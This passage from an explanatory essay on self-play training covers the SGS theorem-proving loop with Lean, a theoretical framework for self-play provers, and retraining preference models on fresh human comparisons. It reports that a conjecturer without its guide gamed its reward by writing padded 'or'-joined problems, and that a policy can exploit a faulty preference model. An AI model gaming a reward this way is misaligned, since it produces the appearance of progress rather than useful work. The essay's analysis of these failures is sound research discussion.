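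The conjecturer earns a reward for problems that the solver occasionally solves. The system multiplies this reward by a score from the third copy, the guide, which rates how relevant and clearly stated each problem is. The guide stays frozen during training. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after reading flawed problems from a test run, so some human judgement went into the guide too.

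After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more of the training problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B solves in four attempts. A problem counted as solved if any of the 7B model's attempts during the run succeeded, and it had about 1,600 attempts at each problem (own calculation). But its success rate with eight attempts also rose steadily, so the improvement was not just luck over many attempts.

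A fairer baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning with the same 7B model on the same problems. That run never solved 1,346 of the problems. SGS solved almost 10% of those, but it generated twice as many proofs. A curve fitted to the SGS run levels off at 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues report as 7% above the reinforcement learning baseline.

Lean prevents the solver from earning rewards for false proofs, but it doesn't check whether a new problem is useful. Without the guide, the conjecturer learned to write long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". These rose from under 10% of the original problems to over 80% of the generated ones. The solver then had more solvable problems to learn from, yet the fitted limit fell by 1.6 points to 65.5%. That drop is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which Bailey and colleagues advise caution. When they did not train the conjecturer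 at all, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the conjecturer could write, and progress slowed further.

The loop can also stop before the solver has mastered the target problems. If every problem has a success rate of zero or one, neither the solver nor the conjecturer gets a useful signal, so the pair has reached a fixed point. This nearly happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The solver's proofs lost their variety, success rates clustered at zero and one, and the conjecturer stopped learning.

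Easier problems help because the solver learns only from the proofs it finds. If it proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 15% chance of finding a proof in 1,600 attempts. If practice on related problems raises the rate to one in 1,000, the chance rises to 80% (own calculation).

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network with links between related ones. If the network is well connected and the trained prover meets the paper's assumptions, the number of proved theorems can, in theory, grow exponentially. This is consistent with the levelling off in SGS, because that curve counts only a fixed set of target problems. A conjecturer can produce ever more provable theorems that do not help prove the targets, and Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to counter this.

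Self-play with formal checks also works for code. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) reports steady improvement on Rust programs with more generated questions and training rounds. The checker proves that a program meets its formal specification, but not that the specification describes what a user wanted, so the method does not extend directly to open-ended requests.

### Fresh human comparisons

For open-ended requests, people could compare some of the new policy's answers after each round, and developers could retrain the preference model on all comparisons so far. The new labels would cover answers the policy currently writes, where a frozen preference model's errors do the most harm.

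In the previous section, a faulty preference model predicts that the odd response z will win 51% of the time, but people always reject it. Once the policy writes z often, twenty human comparisons are enough to expose the error, because a response that really won 51% of the time would lose all twenty less than once in a million tries (own calculation).

Suppose each round of this process adds the same number of comparisons, and the preference model's error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the total, as in simple estimation problems. Then ε_t would shrink like 1/√t, which meets the condition of DSPPO's theorem, so the average policy would approach the equilibrium of people's actual preferences (own calculation). But ε_t is the largest error over all pairs of answers, and people compare only answers that some policy has written, so ε_t may not shrink this fast. Fresh labels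 also reproduce any mistake that people make consistently.

### What enters the loop in each round

| Source of the changes | New information in each round | Where training can end |
|---|---|---|
| Preset schedule (DSPPO) | None about preferences | Average policy at the equilibrium of the trained preference model |
| The model's own judgement | None about correctness | Many fixed points, selected largely by the starting model |
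| Proof or program checker | A verdict on each attempt | Every available problem solved always or never |
| Fresh human comparisons | A choice between two answers | Average policy at the equilibrium of people's preferences, if the preference model learns them |

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and much less when the result is predictable. If a model solves a problem half the time, each verdict carries a full bit, but at a success rate of 1% it carries only 0.08 bits on average (own calculation). A round of SGS yields 26,584 verdicts on the target problems, many of them predictable failures. The conjecturer's task is to find problems whose verdicts are less predictable.

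Lean's verdicts follow from the rules of logic, so a perfect reasoner could work them out without Lean. They help an imperfect model because it cannot predict them reliably. Human preferences do not follow from such rules, so more computation cannot replace new comparisons.
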